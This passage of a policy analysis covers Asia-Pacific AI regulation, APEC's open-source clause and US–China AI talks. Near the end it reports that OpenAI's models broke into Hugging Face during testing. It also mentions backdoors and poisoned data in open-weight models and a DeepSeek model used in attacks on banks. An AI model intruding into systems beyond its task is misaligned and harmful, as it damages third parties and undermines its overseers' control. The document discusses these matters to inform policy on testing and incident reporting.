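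Companies still have reason to prepare because the fines could begin in 2027, but many do not know whether the Act covers them. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The bank could argue that it has no duties under the Act because it provides customers with loans, not AI (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Applicants might then never learn that a machine had assessed them, and could not challenge the result. Kang did not claim that this reading was correct, but wanted the government to rule it out.

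Business groups have the opposite worry. In October, a federation of large companies asked for 19 changes to the Act and complained that AI used only inside a company could face the same rules as a service for customers (박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). Another lawyer takes a middle position, reading the Act as not covering a company just because its staff use AI to summarise documents (이 (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*).

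The uncertainty matters for open-weight models because organisations often download them for internal use. If Kang's bank ran Qwen on its own servers, it could make the same argument, and Alibaba would have no contact with the bank or its customers. Perhaps nobody would then have a duty to check the system. Chung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, raised a related problem at the seminar. A model can be sound when the developer supplies it and become faulty after someone else trains or updates it, and the Act does not adequately settle how the two should share the blame.

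South Korean politicians have proposed both stricter and looser rules. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and control models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would require companies to limit in advance what their AI agents can do. A third would exempt minor uses of AI, such as colour correction, from the labelling requirement.

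In November, the South Korean government's AI strategy committee approved a framework under which ministries are to consider amending existing laws before they write new ones (박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*). Members of the current National Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous assembly's four years. The number of bills is a poor measure of how much regulation has tightened, since many concern promoting AI and most had not become law.

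South Korea's promotion of AI is much further along than its enforcement of AI rules. Its AI action plan for 2026–2028 aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. An amendment passed in October 2026 requires state-funded projects to use a public site, AI Hub, to share the training data they create (이, 2026, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*). This could also help with security, because outsiders can search the shared data for poisoned documents.

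### Governments that chose lighter rules

Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion law in May 2025. The law set up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan national AI policy, and it asks companies to cooperate. If AI violates people's rights, the government can investigate and give advice, but it cannot fine anyone under this law. Japanese officials took a similarly light approach in Chengdu, where they promoted the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process.

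Australia went further toward fewer rules. In September 2024, its government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing before release and continued monitoring after it. In December 2025, it published a national AI plan that left them out. It chose to rely on existing laws and announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and advise regulators. Such an institute could produce the evidence that the open-source clause calls for, but developers don't have to pass its tests.

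Taiwan's AI Basic Act gives most of its duties to the government. Baker McKenzie (2026), an international law firm, explained in January that public bodies must assess the risks and plan how to reduce them before they use AI to deliver services or carry out tasks. This would apply to an agency that downloads an open-weight model for a public chatbot. The digital ministry was working on a system for classifying risks, and Baker McKenzie expected regulators in fields such as finance and health to write their own rules within two years. The Act itself does not fine companies, but these rules could impose stricter duties on them.

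Apart from Viet Nam, the Southeast Asian economies in the table had no general AI law at the start of 2026. Singapore publishes detailed voluntary guidance and free testing software. Indonesia and Thailand were preparing rules, and Malaysia was drafting an AI bill.

Malaysia tightened its export controls in July 2025 by requiring companies to get a permit before exporting advanced American AI chips or sending them through the country. The US government had been concerned that such chips were reaching China through Malaysia. The permit requirement does not affect who can download or use an AI model.

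Governments in the region also put much of their effort into promoting AI use. Singapore's senior minister of state, Tan Kiat How, told the Chengdu meeting about guides that help small firms in particular industries move beyond experiments with AI, Xinhua reported. Thailand's digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, called for more AI training and trusted digital infrastructure, and said including every economy mattered more than which one moved fastest. At the AI forum the next day, participants discussed how to turn existing AI into practical benefits, but also asked developers for more transparency, according to APEC. Small firms may be more willing to use a model if they can see how its developer tested it, so transparency could also promote AI use.

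### Bans and blocks on particular products

Several governments without strict AI laws still acted quickly against individual products, starting with DeepSeek's chatbot, which became popular worldwide in January 2025.

On 31 January 2025, Taiwan's digital ministry told public agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek's service, because it could send their data to China. On 4 February, Australia's Home Affairs Department ordered federal agencies to remove all DeepSeek products, applications and web services from their systems and devices, citing an unacceptable security risk. South Korea's defence, foreign and trade ministries blocked access to DeepSeek on their computers the same week.

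DeepSeek then suspended new downloads of its public app in South Korea on 15 February, on the recommendation of the country's privacy regulator. The regulator found that the company had transferred users' data, including the text of their prompts, abroad without their consent. The app returned on 28 April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

These measures mostly addressed the risk of sending data to the developer. But the Australian order is worded broadly enough that "products" could include weights that an agency runs on its own servers, even though this sends no data to the developer. Agencies would be unwise to assume that such weights are exempt.

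Indonesia blocked Grok, an American chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, after users made sexual images of real women and children with it. Malaysia blocked it a day later. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after xAI added safeguards, and Indonesia did so on 1 February on condition that the company kept its promises.

The Grok case shows that even a government without an AI law can force changes to a closed service. Both governments used their general powers over online services, and the company had to change its product to get its users back. They could not have done this with an open-weight image model, because the people misusing it would have been running their own copies. The police could still prosecute those people, but a regulator would have no single company to pressure.

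### Why smaller economies use models from suppliers they distrust

No other economy in the region has as many leading developers as the United States or China. Other governments that want a capable model in their own language usually have to either rent access to a foreign closed model or adapt a foreign open-weight one. Adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper than training a large model from scratch.

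Language is often the first reason developers in the region adapt foreign models. AI Singapore built SEA-LION on foreign models because the originals handled Southeast Asian languages poorly. The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat then used SEA-LION for their first Sahabat-AI models, which they trained further in Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. SCB 10X, the technology arm of a Thai bank, built its Typhoon models for Thai on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. American and Chinese developers have less reason to do this work for languages with few paying customers.

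Another requirement is control over data. Viet Nam's AI law requires important AI applications in essential sectors, as listed by the prime minister, to run on national infrastructure. An agency can install an open-weight model there, but it could use a closed model only if the developer agreed to install a copy in Viet Nam. Developers rarely do this with their best models, so the rule favours open-weight models in practice, although it does not mention them.

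Governments also worry about losing access to AI models, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. A government may distrust Alibaba and still prefer a model that Alibaba cannot switch off. Wei Sun's remark that the open-source clause helps hesitant governments makes most sense for governments that want this independence, because testing lets them use a supplier's weights without relying on its claims about the model.

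How much distrust matters depends on the government:

- Singapore has built SEA-LION on both American and Chinese models.
- Taiwan regards Chinese AI as a security threat, and its publicly funded TAIDE project built its models on Meta's Llama. It wanted a model that reflects Taiwanese language and culture, and many Chinese models would give Beijing's answers on Taiwan's status.
- South Korea is paying for models that its own companies train from scratch. In January 2026, the science ministry dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from its competition for a national model. Naver's entry used a component for processing images with weights from Qwen, and the ministry decided that it was not independent enough.

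South Korea's approach gives officials the most control, because they can ask a domestic company how it trained the model and what data it used. The ministry objected to the origin of the weights Naver used, but it had not found a backdoor in them. A domestic model can also have security holes, and it may be less capable than the foreign one it replaces.

In July 2026, the South Korean government began a trial of a legal assistant for all civil servants, which runs partly on the national models, according to Shin & Kim's *공무원이 직접 만든 ‘AI 법령 비서’ 시범 개시* (2026). Officials built it in about a month on the government's internal network, and they treat its answers as material for review, not as final legal opinions. Such limits protect the public from mistakes wherever the model was made.

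Few economies could afford to copy South Korea. Papua New Guinea and Peru, for example, would gain more from shared tests of existing models than from trying to build models of their own.

### Who tightened, and who wrote a security rule

The News International's claim fits Viet Nam, which has tightened its control of AI, but describes the region as a whole rather poorly. South Korea has tightened its law but postponed most enforcement, and it could tighten control further by ending the grace period. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked one product and then let it return. Australia loosened its plans, Japan chose advice over penalties, and Taiwan imposed new duties on its own agencies before it regulated companies.

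The governments that tightened their AI rules did so mainly because of harm to users, misleading content and foreign access to data. They did not single out open-weight models, and hardly any of their rules address the specific risks of publishing weights.

South Korea has come closest to a purchasing rule. On 14 July 2026, nine days before the Chengdu meeting, its government approved a decree on which AI products get priority consideration in public purchasing, according to MLex. A company can ask the authorities to confirm that its product qualifies (Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026)). The government introduced the scheme, which took effect on 21 July, to strengthen the AI industry. Confirmation helps a company sell its product, but it is not evidence that the product resists attack.

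A bill introduced on the same day, 21 July, would fit the open-source clause much better. It would require public bodies to carry out a security review before using AI, to control what the AI can access, and to prevent it from leaking public data. These are sensible precautions for a downloaded model, and the agency using the model could take all of them itself. The bill was still before the National Assembly in August.

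South Korea's existing Act also has an article on support for testing and certifying AI safety and trustworthiness (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). The word "support" in the article's title suggests that it provides help for companies that want a certificate rather than requiring them to have one.

Of the nine governments, only Viet Nam has a binding assessment that a system can fail before launch. But the assessment applies to high-risk systems of every kind, and it leaves the security tests to be defined in future standards. It covers the finished system, such as the hospital's assistant, rather than the model alone. This suits open-weight models fairly well, because whoever builds the system is the last party able to test everything together.

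Singapore has the most useful technical guidance. In October 2024, its Cyber Security Agency published guidelines on securing AI systems from planning and development through deployment to the end of their life. They recommend checking where models and data come from, testing for attacks and monitoring the system in use. An official deciding what "strong security assurance through development and deployment" means in practice could start with this list, but compliance is voluntary and the guidelines set no pass mark.

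A common APEC test could combine Singapore's guidance with a requirement like Viet Nam's. Viet Nam's law already encourages cooperation with other countries on recognising conformity assessment results, so a developer might eventually be able to use one set of results in several economies. The governments would first have to agree on what to test.

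## What followed at the APEC summit and in US–China talks

APEC's leaders did not repeat the open-source clause when they met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026, and they avoided the term "AI" almost entirely. In separate talks during the year, Trump and Xi discussed the dangers of AI, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The public accounts of those talks do not mention open models.

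### What the leaders kept from the July text

The Shenzhen Outlook (APEC, 2026) sets out what the leaders agreed on trade, connectivity, innovation and economic growth. Its three paragraphs on innovation include several points from the Chengdu Statement, mostly in weaker or more general form.

| Subject | Ministers, July | Leaders, November |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | Encourage support for models with strong security assurance | Not mentioned |
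| Intellectual property | Respect it while supporting open source | Respect it when developing "digital and emerging technologies" |
| Online scams | "Deep concern" | Named as a risk |
| Deliberate misuse | Of AI and other emerging technologies | Of "digital and emerging technologies" |
| Digital environment | "Safe, secure, reliable, trusted and resilient" | To be strengthened and enhanced |
| Sharing | Of AI knowledge and technologies, voluntarily | Of good practices, voluntarily |

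The leaders dropped the ministers' support for open models but kept the intellectual property condition attached to it. Elsewhere in the Outlook, they promised to better protect and enforce intellectual property rights. A government can therefore cite both the ministers and the leaders if it rejects a model because its developer used distillation without permission, but only the ministers if it wants to support open models.

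The leaders reused a phrase about market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches from the July forum statement published by the Cyberspace Administration of China, but left out the sentence on open source that comes soon after it. They also wrote of "responsible approaches".

The leaders' final text may have left out the ministerial meeting's sentence on open source because it had to summarise a whole year's work. A government may also have objected, since any of the 21 members can keep a sentence out. The texts do not show which happened. Delegates were still negotiating on 17 November, the day before the summit, with AI among the subjects, according to EconoTimes' *APEC Delegates Press for Summit Statement Amid U.S.-China Trade Strains* (2026). The leaders also left out the role of the World Trade Organization for the second year running, as *(Update) APEC Leaders Omit WTO Role in Declaration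 for 2nd Straight Year* (2026) reported.

The Chinese version of the leaders' Outlook, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), lists a digital and AI ministerial meeting among eleven ministerial meetings but does not mention the Chengdu Statement, which that meeting produced. The leaders therefore gave the statement no extra weight. It is still an agreed, non-binding text of APEC's ministers, and the clause remains part of it.

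They were more generous to the foreign and trade ministers, who had met by video on 3 November, and commended the results of that meeting as an important basis for future cooperation. According to Xinhua's *APEC parties should contribute solutions to Asia-Pacific, world development* (2026), China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, asked the ministers to coordinate policy on "digital and intelligent" trade rules. The short report does not mention open source.

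### How "AI" became "digital and emerging technologies"

China had wanted the leaders to produce something on AI. When senior officials met in Dalian in August, a notice from APEC (2026) listed the outcomes China had proposed for the year: a separate one on a regional free trade area, and others on connectivity, artificial intelligence and the digital economy. The notice does not include draft wording.

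The closest thing to an AI outcome is a second text that the leaders endorsed in Shenzhen, a statement on how technology can support jobs and prosperity. Its six paragraphs are mostly about training workers, creating good jobs and helping small firms adopt technology (APEC, 2026). They use the phrase "digital and emerging technologies" fourteen times but mention "AI" only in the name of the APEC AI Initiative, the plan the leaders adopted in 2025. The statement does not cover testing or securing models.

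Some of the wording looks as if somebody had replaced "AI" in a finished draft. The leaders used the awkward phrases "digital and emerging technologies literacy" and "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge", though the economies had used the ordinary phrase "AI literacy" at the July forum.

A stronger clue is that the leaders warned about the misuse of "digital and emerging technologies" in the English version of the Outlook, but in the Chinese version they warned about "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" (人工智能和其他新兴技术), the phrase the ministers had used in July. The most likely explanation is that the drafters began with the July sentence, changed the English late in the negotiations and did not change the Chinese to match. A translator could also have chosen the more specific term deliberately.

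No government is on record as having asked for the change, but the circumstances point to the United States. APEC leaders had used "artificial intelligence" in the Gyeongju Declaration of APEC (2025), and the American delegation accepted "AI" in Chengdu in July 2026. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI. After the Washington summit in September, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The older term had almost disappeared by November, two months after the summit.

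If Washington would no longer accept the term "artificial intelligence" and other governments did not want "super intelligence", a phrase that avoids both would have been an easy compromise. This is an inference from the dates. Another government might have wanted broader wording, for example to include robots or digital payments.

The change matters in practice because "digital and emerging technologies" covers everything from online customs forms to drones. An economy can report progress on them without doing anything about AI models, let alone the security of models that anyone can download.

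### Which APEC bodies carry the work

After Shenzhen, APEC has several separate strands of work that touch on AI. None of them includes an instruction to examine open models.

| Text | Who carries the work | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| APEC AI Initiative, 2025 | The two digital working groups | Review progress every year, with a final review in 2030 |
| Chengdu Statement, open-source clause | Nobody named | Nothing |
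| AI forum statement, July 2026 | Digital Economy Steering Group | Hold AI policy dialogues at its plenary meetings |
| Technology and employment statement, November 2026 | Human Resource Development Working Group, with other groups | Report in the senior officials' yearly report on economic and technical cooperation |

The newest task went to a group that deals with jobs and training, which makes sense for a statement on employment, but the group is an unlikely place to work out how to test a model for backdoors. The statement allows other APEC groups to help within their mandates, and asks them to work closely with APEC's business advisory council where appropriate.

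The Outlook's most useful sentence for the open-source clause is in paragraph 10, on connectivity, where the leaders promised to strengthen cooperation on standards and conformity assessment procedures. They probably had ordinary goods in mind, since the passage is about transport, trade and the business environment, but the wording is not limited to goods. If Singapore, for example, proposed a shared test for downloadable models, it could cite the ministers in support of its aim and the leaders' promise in support of using a common test.

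Viet Nam takes over as host in 2027 and will draft the agenda. Its AI law promotes open-source code and encourages mutual recognition of conformity assessments, so it would have reasons to return to the subject. It would still need the other economies to agree, including any that may have objected in Shenzhen.

### From Beijing to Washington

The United States and China held their talks on a separate timetable. Trump discussed guardrails for AI with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but the two sides signed nothing, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* before their next meeting.

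By late September, the Americans had a more definite proposal. After talks in New York with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had put the framework for an AI dialogue on paper. The United States had also suggested an emergency hotline. The blog post *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper* (Mark, 2026), which relies on the Japanese news agency Kyodo, gives only the American account of the framework.

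Xi then came to Washington for a three-day summit. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), on 24 September he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new restrictions. Trump said he was reluctant to add them because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

On 26 September, the US and China announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News reported no major breakthrough, but analysts told it that the working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

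Bessent described the plans in more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to do three things:

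- alert each other directly to serious incidents
- exchange good practice in testing advanced models before their release
- exchange good practice in keeping human judgment in command of the technology

The second item comes closest to the open-source clause. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can recall them, but neither government has a strong scheme of its own for such models. The American voluntary framework excludes open models, and China's draft export rules would automatically license open releases and do not mention a security test. If officials only compared their existing systems, they might spend most of their time on closed models.

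### What Trump and Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed how to define it.

The next day, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to develop joint guardrails, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported. This is a noticeable change from September, but the rules are still to be written, and Trump did not explain what they would cover. "Minimum" guardrails might be few enough to ease his earlier worry about American leadership.

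Bessent was more specific in a CNBC interview the same day, when he counted an understanding on military AI among the trip's main achievements. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes. Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries Reuters' account of the interview.

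The first version covers every military decision, while the second covers only the start of large operations. The second would therefore exclude small operations and allow a machine to choose targets by itself once a person had given the order to begin. It is also unclear what "involved" requires, since the word describes both an officer who studies each target for an hour and one who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute.

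It is also unclear what an understanding about "SI" would cover, because Trump and Xi left the term undefined. Bessent used it for AI as a whole, including systems in use today, but researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. Under that stricter meaning, the understanding might not apply to any current weapon.

Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

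An earlier understanding between the two countries was narrower but easier to interpret. In November 2024, at the APEC summit in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That decision is rare and easy to identify, while a general rule on military AI has to cover thousands of smaller ones, many of which already involve software.

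### What both governments have confirmed

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 talks comes from American officials.

| Item | Who announced it | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on guardrails, May | Press reports | Nothing signed |
| Framework for a dialogue, September | Bessent | On paper, according to Bessent |
| Channel for AI incidents, 26 September | Both governments | Official announcements, without details of staffing or follow-up |
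| "Super intelligence" as the agreed term, September | White House | White House statement |
| Exchange of testing practices, 10 November | Bessent | His prepared speech |
| Joint guardrails, 19–20 November | Trump | No text quoted |
| Humans in military decisions, 20 November | Bessent | No text quoted |

The incident channel is the best established item because both governments announced it. The military understanding is plausible, since Xi had argued for human control in September. But agreeing on a general aim is different from accepting a rule, and the two sentences Bessent gave CNBC would amount to different rules.

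China may not have accepted "super intelligence" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence". The Chinese version of the Outlook uses 人工智能, the normal word for AI, three times, once in the warning about misuse and twice in the names of the AI Initiative and the ministerial meeting. Neither of the leaders' texts uses a Chinese equivalent of "super intelligence".

It is also uncertain whether the promised dialogue has begun. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent said the two countries had launched it. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Bessent had expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, and it may have. But the reports of what he and Trump said after the summit about the presidents' agreements don't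 mention any meeting of officials with a date, a delegation or results.

Those reports do not mention open models. Bessent came closest when he told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Most of the leading Chinese models can be downloaded, so he may have meant open-weight models. If so, he presented them as a reason to compete with China, while the ministers in Chengdu had encouraged support for secure ones.

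### How the incident channel would handle a downloadable model

According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly when one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. Public statements did not cover how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, who would staff the channel, or what would happen after an alert. Open-weight models add a further difficulty because their developers may not know about an incident.

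The channel would suit an incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fairly well. OpenAI's models caused the break-in while the company was testing them, so OpenAI could examine its own records and inform the American government. If the models had attacked a Chinese company instead, Washington could have warned Beijing that the intrusion was an accident, not a deliberate attack. The dialogue is meant to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

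The attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker used a DeepSeek model, would be a much harder case for the channel. If the attacker had downloaded the weights and run them privately, DeepSeek would have received no requests and noticed nothing, so the Chinese government would have had nothing to report. South Korean investigators would probably have been the first to know, but South Korea is not part of the channel.

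Bessent's description does not make clear whether a backdoor that nobody has used counts as an "incident". Even if it does, and Alibaba found one in a version of Qwen, the warning would go to Washington. AI Singapore, which built SEA-LION on Qwen, would have to hear about it from somebody else. The Chengdu Statement does not require any economy to pass the warning on.

The two governments could reduce these problems by agreeing to report serious weaknesses as well as attacks, and to share warnings with other countries whose organisations use the model. Both steps would require China and the United States each to admit faults in products it wants other countries to adopt. APEC's working groups could help share the warnings, since officials from all 21 economies already meet there.

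### Whether the talks matter more than the clause

The main argument for giving the talks more weight is that the United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers. If the two governments agreed to test models before release, they could affect almost every advanced model that other countries use. The 19 other APEC economies cannot achieve this by encouraging one another. The talks also involve presidents, who can give orders to their governments, while APEC's leaders chose not to repeat what their ministers had written.

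The incident channel also calls for more specific action than the open-source clause does. A government that receives an alert can warn its hospitals or disconnect a system.

The clause does, however, have exact words that both governments accepted and anybody can quote. Trump's joint guardrails have no published wording, and Bessent gave two versions of the military understanding in one interview. The presidents' agreements may also depend heavily on how well the two men are getting along. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will probably also have to discuss tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. If those negotiations fail, the AI talks could suffer, although Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding. The Shenzhen summit went ahead even though the United States tightened its restrictions on chips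 for China that same week.

The clause and the talks also affect each other. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, met American officials in Washington during the week of the Chengdu meeting, and opened the APEC officials' meeting in Dalian a month later. If the White House's new vocabulary pushed "AI" out of the APEC texts, then the US–China talks shaped what all 21 APEC members could write. Before the summit, a senior official assured Reuters that new tensions between the United States and China would not derail the joint statement.

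A successful exchange on testing could help APEC considerably. A ministry in Thailand or Peru now has to choose between CAISI's evaluations, which come from a department that promotes American AI, and a Chinese developer's own claims. If American and Chinese testers agreed on even one method, such as one for measuring how easily an attacker can hijack an agent, the ministry could use it to compare models from both countries and trust the results more.

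The help could also go the other way. Many of the people who run Chinese and American open-weight models are in neither country. Organisations such as AI Singapore see how the models behave in other languages and after further training, conditions the original developers may never test. Without a way to collect these organisations' findings, the two governments would learn about many problems late.

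But the dependence is limited, because Singapore has already published security guidelines without waiting for Washington or Beijing, and a few economies could agree on shared tests on their own. They would find it harder to make a large developer take part. A developer might ignore a test that only Singapore and Viet Nam require, but would have more reason to pass one its own government had helped write.
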